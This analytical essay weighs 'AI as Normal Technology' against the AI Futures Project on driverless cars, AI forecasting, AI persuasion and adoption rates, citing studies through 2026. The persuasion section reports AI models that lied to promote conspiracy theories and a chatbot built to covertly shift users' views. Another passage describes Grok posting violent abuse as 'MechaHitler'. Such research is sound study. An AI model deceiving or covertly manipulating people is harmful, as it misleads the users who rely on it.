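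AI has also advanced quickly in mathematics, including the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams cites. Narayanan and Kapoor can easily accept such progress because mathematics is more like chess than driving, in that failed attempts do little harm and nobody has to wait for a physical experiment. But this also means that a lot of important work can accelerate despite their speed limit. Automating AI research falls in between, because its experiments need scarce chips but seldom endanger the public.

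### Driverless cars in 2026

Self-driving cars, the essay's main example, have changed a good deal since it was published. Waymo was operating in 15 American cities by October 2026 and giving over 500,000 paid rides a week, according to *Robotaxi，光会“开车”还不够* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The article also cites a study of about 50 million miles that found 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

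Waymo now expands its robotaxi service within weeks. It began admitting members of the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Six weeks later, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in San Diego or Tampa could hail a ride. At the end of October, the company added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The services in the new cities are still small. Bloomberg estimated that Denver had a few dozen cars, compared with more than 1,200 in San Francisco (cited in Herger 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

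Waymo evidently didn't have to teach its cars to drive from scratch in Tampa. Transfer from one city to another is easier than transfer from a simulator, but this suggests that later successes don't each need the two decades that the first one took. Caution was one reason the first took so long, but for much of that time the cars also lacked good enough methods for recognising what was around them.

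Waymo is still learning from driving on real roads, though. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed state regulator figures showing that Waymo gave 1.53 million rides in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier. But it had kept its cars off the freeways for more than two months until late July, and rides for the whole quarter fell by 3%. Remote staff helped a stopped car about four times per 100 rides, and the rate per mile was no better than in the previous quarter. Collisions, counting even the slightest contact, fell from roughly ten per million miles to six. Huxiu reports that a power cut in San Francisco, and later the Independence Day crowds, stranded many Waymo cars and paralysed traffic. Waymo had driven in the city for years before it met those conditions at that scale.

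Getting permission to operate can take longer than learning to drive. Waymo had planned to start commercial service in London in September, but it still had no permit in the middle of that month, Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*. Tesla is at an earlier stage than Waymo, which drives a million miles in California in less than three days. On 3 September, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed a total of one million miles without a safety monitor in the car, up from 380,000 in late July, according to James (2026) in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*.

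### Limits that might survive superintelligence

Even an AI that learned faster than any person might have to wait for factories. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) divides the usual forecast of wild technological change into two claims. The first is that automated AI research would quickly produce AI far better than human experts, which Epoch's researchers find quite plausible. The second is that enough of these AIs could build technologies like molecular nanotechnology within a couple of years. The researchers quote Cotra predicting this, and say that almost nobody has worked out how hard such technologies are to build.

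Epoch's researchers propose choosing one technology, stating exactly what the AIs can do and how many there are, and then estimating the time and resources required. This kind of work has succeeded before. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could get a rocket into space and that gunpowder could not, 41 years before a rocket got there. The researchers admit that they selected successful examples, and that the record might look much worse if it included all the failed attempts.

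They know of only one public study of the kind they want, by Damon Binder, and it gives the forecasters some support. Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in size in a matter of weeks. If it doubled every four weeks, it would grow about 8,000-fold in a year. But the calculation assumes that the robots already exist. Engineers also understand the physics of solar power, so the study is little help in judging a case like a drug whose side effects take years to appear.

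Biology and construction would constrain a superintelligence whatever people wanted, but governments can lift bans on risky experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor hope they won't, while in *AI 2027* the American government cuts regulation.

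## Whether AI can far surpass human experts at forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI could become vastly better than people at most of the work that matters, however well it learns. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they predicted that it would not become vastly better at two kinds of work, forecasting and persuasion. By December 2026, the best AI systems roughly matched expert human forecasters and had surpassed human experts at changing people's opinions in text conversations. Neither result quite refutes Narayanan and Kapoor, because they worded both predictions narrowly.

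### Intelligence and power

Arguments about superintelligence often place animals, people and AI on a single scale of intelligence, with AI eventually far above people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to compare species in this way. They also think the comparison should be of power, because that is what matters for society. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment", and people have gained it mainly through technology. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor write that modern humans are in a sense already superintelligent compared with people who had no technology.

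Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI should be compared with people who have tools, including AI. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. They make an exception for tasks that reward very fast calculation, such as chess, where a person paired with a program can hardly do better than play the program's moves. But they think few real-world tasks are like this. For those that are, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast parts with narrow tools and leave people in charge of the whole.

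In the AI Futures Project reply, Alexander answered the complaint about definitions by citing a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, which uses the same kind of argument to conclude that no machine could be larger than a human. Size has no single scale either. It is unclear whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, a hot air balloon might have negative size by weight, and a person standing on a train is arguably larger than the train. Yet a jumbo jet is obviously larger than a person. Alexander wrote that the same is true of intelligence, since nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew.

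The parody is a good answer to the claim that intelligence is too vague to compare. It is less effective against the point about tools, which the person on the train is meant to mock. Comparing an AI with a person who has the same AI is only interesting if the person adds something, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that in chess the person adds almost nothing. The two sides therefore disagree about how many important tasks resemble chess, which is a question of fact. Alexander also thought that much of the danger would remain even if very few did, because AIs only as able as the most brilliant people would still run many times faster, and companies could make as many as they liked.

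### Irreducible error and the two predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor think that many tasks differ from chess in having a high *irreducible error*, the part of the error that no skill can remove because the outcome depends partly on chance. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, makes the idea precise. It is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that, given everything anyone can find out, a candidate has a 70% chance of winning. A forecaster who gives the candidate a probability of p will on average score

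(p − 0.7)² + 0.7 × 0.3

The first part is the forecaster's own error, which a perfect forecaster reduces to zero. No forecaster can reduce the second part, so 0.21 is the minimum average score. Someone who wrongly says 90% will average 0.25, which is not much worse than 0.21. If human experts already score close to the minimum, even a superintelligence could improve on their scores only slightly.

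Narayanan and Kapoor thought human performance was close to this limit in both forecasting and persuasion. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They also predicted that it would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. The second prediction matters more for safety, because they think people can control AI much more easily if it has no superhuman ability to persuade them.

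They admitted they were unsure how much both predictions should allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience when persuading someone or poor calibration when forecasting. (When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.) They also did not define "meaningfully" with a number.

Alexander agreed that some error is irreducible, but saw no reason for the limit to be at the human level. He argued that better experts, or people with better methods, keep surpassing those whom everyone considers the peak of human ability. He wrote that Narayanan and Kapoor would have put the limit of forecasting at professional pundits in 1980, at superforecasters (the unusually accurate people whom the researcher Philip Tetlock identified) in 2010, and at teams of superforecasters without tools in 2020. He also argued that someone who had only ever seen their own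 village could not have predicted a persuader like Ronald Reagan. He conceded that forecasting was a well-chosen example with perhaps little room for improvement, and added in a footnote that people might already be at the limit.

A reader commented on the essay that records like these often improve by smaller and smaller amounts. Each generation of runners, for example, beats the last by a smaller margin, and none has been far faster than the rest. The comment seems right. Alexander's history is good evidence that today's best forecasters could be surpassed, but weak evidence that anyone could be far better.

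Narayanan and Kapoor objected to his argument about the savanna because they had never proposed a biological limit. They also explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that irreducible error depends on the information available. Better polling, for example, makes better forecasts possible. Suppose a new poll could sort the candidates with a 70% chance of winning into two equal groups, one with a 95% chance and one with a 45% chance. The best achievable average score would then fall from 0.21 to about 0.15. They expect AI to contribute to such advances, and human teams to benefit from them too. They claim only that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't reward enormous amounts of computation, so a trained team with simple tools can forecast nearly as well as the available information allows.

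This clarification makes the prediction more plausible but harder to test. A human team that is allowed to consult the AI can always copy its forecast, so the AI could never beat the team by much. The prediction is meaningful only if the team is limited to simple tools, as the original wording suggests, or has to improve on the AI's answer.

### Forecasting

In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead of AI systems on ForecastBench, a benchmark in which people and AI systems estimate the probabilities of future events. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.081, against 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. A month later, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described a system whose results on the same benchmark were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. In July 2026, the Forecasting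 Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported the same for several models in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing AI that keeps improving with a human baseline from a single exercise in 2024. The objection is sound, though the company has an interest in the answer. It especially matters here because Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to improve as their tools do.

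ForecastBench also covers much more than geopolitics. Epoch AI explains that it combines questions from prediction markets with questions that a program generates from databases, including ones on armed conflict, economic statistics and share prices. Good Judgment notes in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the two kinds count equally towards the overall score, and that most of the questions with known answers are short-term.

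The forecasting site Metaculus runs a better test, in which AI competes against people forecasting at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. The score is zero if the teams did equally well and negative if the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score per question | Was the professionals' lead statistically significant? |
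|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals' lead last summer was so small that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much more than nine times in ten. But only the best bots have caught up. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and four of the ten professionals each beat every bot.

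Alexander had expected something like this. In July, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), he extended an earlier trend to estimate that the best AIs scored about 31 on a Metaculus scale where top professionals scored 36. He expected the AIs to catch up in about six months. In November, he wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI equalled or beat the best humans on traditional questions.

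The evidence that AI has equalled human experts at forecasting is much better than the evidence that it has beaten them. AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August, including first, but de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, likened such standings to exhibition results. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he had no reason to play them down. Alexander also believed a founder who told him that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, but founders whose systems lost money would be less likely to mention their results.

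Market prices offer some evidence about irreducible error. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the ForecastBench questions on which forecasters are given the current market price. By 11 August, 442 forecasters had done worse than if they had copied the price, and none had reliably done better. An AI system called Cassi and the superforecasters' median came closest. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this result if the price already contained nearly all the useful information. But forecasters and traders might all be missing the same things, in which case a better forecaster could still do better than the price.

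De Neufville's account of how AI caught up fits less well with "AI as Normal Technology". He thinks AI's main advantage is speed, because in half an hour it can do research that would take him a week. For one Metaculus question, an agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. More computation does therefore improve forecasts, though so far it has brought AI level with the experts and not far past them. He also thinks that some of AI's remaining faults, such as trouble reading certain web pages, should be easy to fix, which suggests that its forecasts can still improve.

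The prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams still stood in December 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor did not make the stronger claim that expert teams would stay clearly ahead, which would have proved false. Further seasons should be more informative, because the bots' score should settle near zero if Narayanan and Kapoor are right and become clearly positive if Alexander is right. Alexander also lists kinds of questions on which nobody yet knows whether AI will do as well, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Governments often need this sort of forecast.

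Even when AI and human forecasters are equally accurate, the AI is also much cheaper and faster. Alexander asked an AI forecaster how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It answered 7% after five minutes, at a cost of $8. A human superforecaster gave him 5% to 10%. He wrote that hiring a team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. If power is what matters, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, cheap expert forecasts could matter a great deal even if they never become more accurate.

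### Persuasion

AI has done better at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change with that of a control group, which chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. They gave the human persuaders cash prizes. They also let the debaters among them choose the topics, and paid them to prepare.

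| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI moved opinions about one and a half times as far as the elite debaters did. The researchers then let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The debaters' results then improved by about one point, which could have been chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

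The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Across the experiments, the number of claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did.

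Narayanan and Kapoor could say that the AI's advantage was only speed, which they had already granted as a human limitation. But they also wrote that speed is irrelevant to most tasks, and nobody has to slow the AI down outside an experiment. A better defence is that the human persuaders lacked a very simple tool. They couldn't paste in answers they had prepared, because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting to stop people from using AI.

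More importantly, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests, which these experiments don't test. People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and doing so may be sensible if the arguments are good. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which deceives them. Getting people to harm their own interests would usually take something closer to manipulation.

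The fourth experiment is a closer test because it involved real money. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 professional fundraisers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average donation by about 7 pence compared with the control group, and the AI by about 21 pence.

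Narayanan and Kapoor had already questioned this kind of test in their essay, which discusses an earlier study where an AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity. They pointed out that people often donate willingly, so the result is weak evidence about whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. The same objection applies to the £1 donation in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, who themselves call it low-stakes. A proper test would have to involve something people would regret, such as sending their savings to a fraudster or giving away a work password. Researchers can't ethically let that harm happen, so they would probably have to rely on simulations or records of actual fraud.

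Making people believe falsehoods is arguably closer to harming their interests. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI models discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Models allowed to lie could substantially raise belief in a theory as well as lower it, though later corrections undid the increase. Models told to use only accurate information were much worse at promoting the theories. Conversations that promoted a theory had little effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterwards, so a changed belief evidently doesn't always change what people do.

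The effects on opinion also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

AI may persuade people much less in everyday use than in a conversation set up for persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single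 open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

This experiment didn't compare AI with human persuaders, so it can't show which is better. It does suggest a persuasive AI needs people's attention before it can do much. Political campaigns already have ways to get attention, and in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that AI models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. But in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them. Successful covert influence would be hard to see, so this lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring.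 Still, Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a large gap between what AI can do in a test and what it changes in the world.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. That prediction still stands, mainly because none of these experiments tested it. The broader claim that AI cannot meaningfully outperform trained people at persuasion is false, at least for changing opinions in text conversations. This also weakens the paper's argument for its narrower prediction, which was that human persuaders are already close to the limit. If AI turns out to be no better than people at persuading someone to act against their own interests, the more likely explanation will be that people resist such requests, whoever makes them.

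## How fast AI is being adopted, and whose adoption matters

An AI capability changes little until somebody uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI is spreading through society at a familiar, slow pace. Alexander, writing for the forecasters, thinks it may be the fastest-spreading technology ever. Both sides cite surveys, sometimes of the same profession, and much of their disagreement comes from counting different things. The forecasters also argue that a few eager adopters could matter more than everyone else, whatever the average rate of adoption.

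### From a method to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor adapted an established theory of how innovations spread, and divide the process into four stages. Slides by Narayanan illustrate them with software:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Innovation, or making products | An AI code editor | Trials of whether the product helps its users | Unreliable products |
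| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning and safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Economic statistics | Reorganisation, laws and norms |

Narayanan explained the last row in a conversation with the publisher Tim O'Reilly. Today, thousands of companies buy the same program and change how they work to suit it. If AI could write complex business software from a prompt, developers might instead ask each client what it needed and generate a program on the spot. Narayanan expects this change to take decades and thinks its pace depends little on how fast AI improves.

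"AI as Normal Technology" uses electrification as its main precedent for AI adoption. The economic historian Paul David found that electric dynamos barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electrifying buildings designed for steam until they rearranged whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed their hiring and training.

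In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new capability overnight, but that doesn't show how many of them use it, for how long or for what. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize a popular chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in two months, far sooner than Facebook or Netflix did. They object that social networks are useless until other people join, and that Netflix required a subscription. Two months is also too short for people to change how they work, and a year later ChatGPT had apparently grown only to 200 million users.

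That slowdown didn't last. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* (2026) reports that OpenAI passed a billion users by the end of July 2026. OpenAI also said that people send about 50% more messages a day six months after joining, and use ChatGPT for about twice as many types of work. This is evidence of deeper as well as wider use, though it comes from the company and doesn't show how important the work is.

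Narayanan and Kapoor admit that AI adoption feels unusually fast and no longer dismiss the feeling as a bias. In the 1990s, people had years to get used to the internet while computers became cheaper and connections improved. New AI features reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor think instant deployment makes diffusion feel dramatically faster but has probably made it only slightly faster.

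### The disputed figures

The two sides rely on these statistics, which mostly describe 2024 and 2025:

| Figure | Cited by | What it measures | Speed or depth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of US adults | Both | Any use of generative AI, at work or at home | Speed |
| 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours | Both | Time spent working with generative AI | Depth |
| 76% of doctors | Alexander | Use in clinical decisions, among doctors who already used chatbots | Depth, but only among users |
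| 12% of doctors | Narayanan and Kapoor | Use of AI to assist diagnosis | Depth |
| 19% to 79% of lawyers in a year | Alexander | Any use, however slight | Speed |
| Under 1% of ChatGPT users | Narayanan and Kapoor | Daily use of reasoning models, among people who didn't pay | Depth |

The 76% figure is the weakest of these. In the AI Futures Project reply, Alexander wrote that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making, and that the number felt right to him as a doctor. It comes from a poll by Fierce Healthcare and Sermo, a social network for doctors. The American Hospital Association's *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024) explains that just over 100 doctors responded, and that only those who already used general-purpose chatbots could take part. If half of all doctors used chatbots at the time, the share among all doctors would have been 38%.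 Nearly all respondents also said they checked the answers to some extent.

The 12% comes from a better survey, in which the American Medical Association (AMA) questioned nearly 1,200 doctors. Henry (2025), in *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI*, reports that 66% of them used AI in 2024, up from 38% a year earlier, but that use for "assistive diagnosis" rose only from 11% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this use as asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, which is narrower than the AMA's wording. They consider it sensible because even unreliable AI can help people catch errors, and they expect malpractice law and professional codes to restrain doctors from reckless uses.

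The figure may also miss the kind of use Alexander had in mind. He and his colleagues often type in a treatment plan and ask the AI whether they have overlooked anything. A doctor who does this might not call it diagnosis.

By 2026, 81% of doctors in the AMA's survey used AI and 17% used it to assist diagnosis (Kevin O'Reilly, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, AMA, 2026). The biggest growth was in summarising medical research and standards of care, from 6% in 2023 to 39%. Doctors have taken up AI quickly, but mostly for reading and writing. Some of that reading must influence treatment, but the survey doesn't measure how much.

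The figures for lawyers come from Clio, which sells software to law firms. Alexander used them as evidence that AI already influences who goes to prison. LawSites' *AI Adoption by Legal Professionals Jumps from 19% to 79%* (2024) reports that only 8% had adopted AI universally and 17% widely, while 34% had adopted it minimally. Other surveys found much lower use in the same year. The American Bar Association found that 30% of 512 lawyers in private practice used AI, up from 11% in 2023, according to LawSites' *ABA Tech Survey Finds Growing Adoption of AI in Legal Practice* (2025). Another legal technology company, 8am, found that 27% of legal professionals used general-purpose AI tools for work in 2024.

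The surveys also differ on what happened next. Clio's figure stayed at 79% in 2025, according to 2Civility. 8am's more than doubled, though law firms lagged far behind individual lawyers, according to LawSites' *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026). All three surveys found at least one year of very fast growth, so Alexander was right about the speed. But his 79% figure makes little distinction between lawyers who tried ChatGPT once and those who use it for every brief.

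The "under 1%" figure also needs correcting, because it covers only free users of ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), said that after GPT-5 came out, daily use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. The guide applies the 1% to ChatGPT users in general, although Narayanan gave Tim O'Reilly both figures.

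Narayanan took the low numbers as proof that people learn new habits slowly. But use among free users rose at least sevenfold within days once ChatGPT began choosing the model for them, which suggests that a better product had removed the need to learn. This fits the second of Narayanan and Kapoor's stages, but it also shows that some barriers to diffusion can disappear very quickly.

### What the hours imply

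The first two figures in the table come from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). They surveyed about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2024 and found that 39.4% used generative AI. Among people with jobs, 28% used it at work, but only 10.6% did so every day.

They estimated the effect on productivity by multiplying the share of hours in which people used AI by how much more they got done in those hours. For the second number they took 25%, the median result of five randomised studies:

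- **Low estimate:** 0.5% of hours × 25% = 0.125%
- **High estimate:** 3.5% of hours × 25% = 0.875%

The economy would therefore produce between 0.125% and 0.875% more per hour of work than without AI. This would be a one-off gain unless use kept growing. Bick and his colleagues warned that results from small studies might not hold across the whole economy.

They also found that people had adopted generative AI faster than the personal computer, with 39.5% using it after two years, compared with 20% for the computer after three. Narayanan and Kapoor object that computers were expensive and that people may have used them for more hours. The survey partly supports them, because the difference came from use at home. At work, the two technologies had spread at similar rates.

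Alexander replied that hours are a poor measure of how much a technology matters. He pointed out that people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, but it has transformed shopping. He also expected the hours to rise quickly.

Generative AI use at work has risen, though not explosively. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, follows the same survey to the second quarter of 2026. In just under two years, the share of workers who had used generative AI for their job in the past week grew from 28.2% to 39.2%, and the share of work hours in which they used it grew from 4.1% to 6.3%. The work-hours figures can't be compared directly with the original range of 0.5% to 3.5%. As FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* explains, respondents choose a bracket, such as 15 minutes to an hour a day, and the newer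 series uses the midpoint between the lowest and highest totals their answers allow.

At that rate of growth, AI-assisted hours would double about every three years and reach half of all work around 2035. This crude extrapolation suggests a pace between the two accounts. It is too slow for AI to transform the economy in a year or two, but fast enough that the change Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades might take only a few.

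Applying the same 25% gain to 6.3% of hours gives a productivity effect of about 1.6%. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, instead ask people who used AI how many more hours they would have needed without it. The answers imply that AI saved 1.6% of all work hours in early 2025 and 2.2% a year later. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) gives a similar estimate of 1.4% across the workforce, or 3.8% among people who had used AI in the previous week. About half of those users saved almost no time, a small group saved more than 20%, and some people took longer than before. Workers may also spend the saved time on something other than extra work, in which case the savings would not appear in productivity statistics.

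Bick and his colleagues have since looked at which tasks people use AI for. In the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), they describe adoption as "widespread but shallow." In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by a majority of the people who do them.

Some of their results are close to what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. Only 16.8% of medical secretaries use AI, although a common measure of what AI can do predicts 61%. The researchers attribute such gaps partly to privacy rules and the consequences of errors. They also found that people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, which suggests that learning takes time. Other results fit less well with the theory that institutions adopt AI slowly. Almost half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI, about twice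 the predicted share, and workers often seem to find uses for it when they are free to decide how to do their jobs.

Even basic user counts remain uncertain, and survey results differ much more on the level of use than on the direction of change. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in an October 2025 Federal Reserve survey, only one in four workers used generative AI on the job, well below the other survey's figures.

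Alexander suggested that the simplest measure of how much AI matters to people may be how much they pay for it. AI companies' revenue has grown very fast, slightly ahead of the forecast in *AI 2027*. Revenue is better evidence than a count of users, because customers seldom keep paying for something they have stopped using, but it doesn't measure what customers produce with AI.

### More code, fewer new programs

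Programmers have adopted AI sooner and more thoroughly than almost anyone else, so their work is a good place to look for the difference. Coding agents, which can carry out a whole programming task, became popular in the first half of 2025. *Agentic Much?* (2026) examined 128,018 projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, and estimated that programmers were using coding agents in 22% to 29% of them by February 2026.

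Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They compared each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The effects shrank at each step from writing code to publishing a program:

| Measure of output | Increase with all AI tools |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | 180% |
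| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (published versions of a program) | 30% |

Demirer and his colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. Developers were publishing more new apps, but use of new apps in the three months after launch hadn't increased. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need longer to find them.

They explain the shrinking gains by bottlenecks at the stages where people still do the work, such as reviewing code. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, meaning that one is a poor replacement for the other. As an illustration, suppose that a stage of the work depends equally on the supply of code and on people reviewing it. If AI multiplies the code by x and the reviewers do no more than before, then with this elasticity the output of the stage grows by a factor of

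((x⁻³ + 1) / 2)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by about 21%. An unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%.

This strongly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a large gain in one task can bring a much smaller gain in what reaches the public. But the study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, and it measures quality only indirectly. More importantly, the limit on what reaches the public holds only as long as people do the work at the bottleneck.

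*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He and colleagues, examines 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double. The company's total reached 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Many human reviewers also began approving changes without comment.

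The quality of the code did not obviously suffer, since developers later reversed a slightly smaller share of the changes than before. But reversals reflect only the faults that somebody notices, and pull requests, like commits, are an early stage of production, so the doubling doesn't show that customers got twice as much useful software.

The firm nonetheless reorganised how it checks code in about a year, whereas redesigning factories took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that companies would be tempted to remove such human checks, but that the resulting risks would hold them back. Those risks evidently didn't hold this firm back much. But it is one software company acting on orders from the top, and a hospital might find the same change much harder.

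### The most aggressive adopters

Average adoption rates could mislead even if everyone agreed on them, because they can hide slow adoption in some fields. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI spreads slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. They cited their review of about 50 programs that predict people's behaviour, for example to help set bail, most of which used decades-old statistical methods. They also described a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its predictions relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

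Alexander thinks these examples show only how the most cautious institutions behaved in the 2010s. To install a sepsis tool, a hospital had to hold long meetings, pay millions of dollars and train its staff. A doctor who wants to consult ChatGPT opens it, often without asking anyone. Alexander therefore argues that the speed of adoption will depend on the most aggressive users rather than the most conservative.

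Alexander's example of aggressive adoption is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. In July 2025, after xAI released what Alexander called an untested update, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it to settle questions of fact.

Grok is good evidence that a company can release a product carelessly and keep its users, but not that this would hold for tasks where errors have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor had already described similar failures, including an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that behaved strangely in long conversations, and had noted that the stakes were low.

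Alexander's second example, which has higher stakes, is the Trump administration's tariffs. On the day *AI 2027* came out, several news outlets reported that the administration might have used AI to set them. The formula made little economic sense, but it matched what four popular AI models recommended when people asked how to calculate tariffs. The government denied using AI, though Alexander says it would not explain who had calculated the rates or how. The match doesn't prove that the administration used AI, since an official could have come up with the same crude formula independently.

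Even as a hypothetical, though, this case shows a weakness in the surveys. An official could have got the tariff rates from a chatbot in a few minutes, too little time to noticeably change the national total of work hours. People might spend a thousand times as long using AI to polish emails. Hours are useful for estimating productivity, but they don't measure how much power people are handing to AI.

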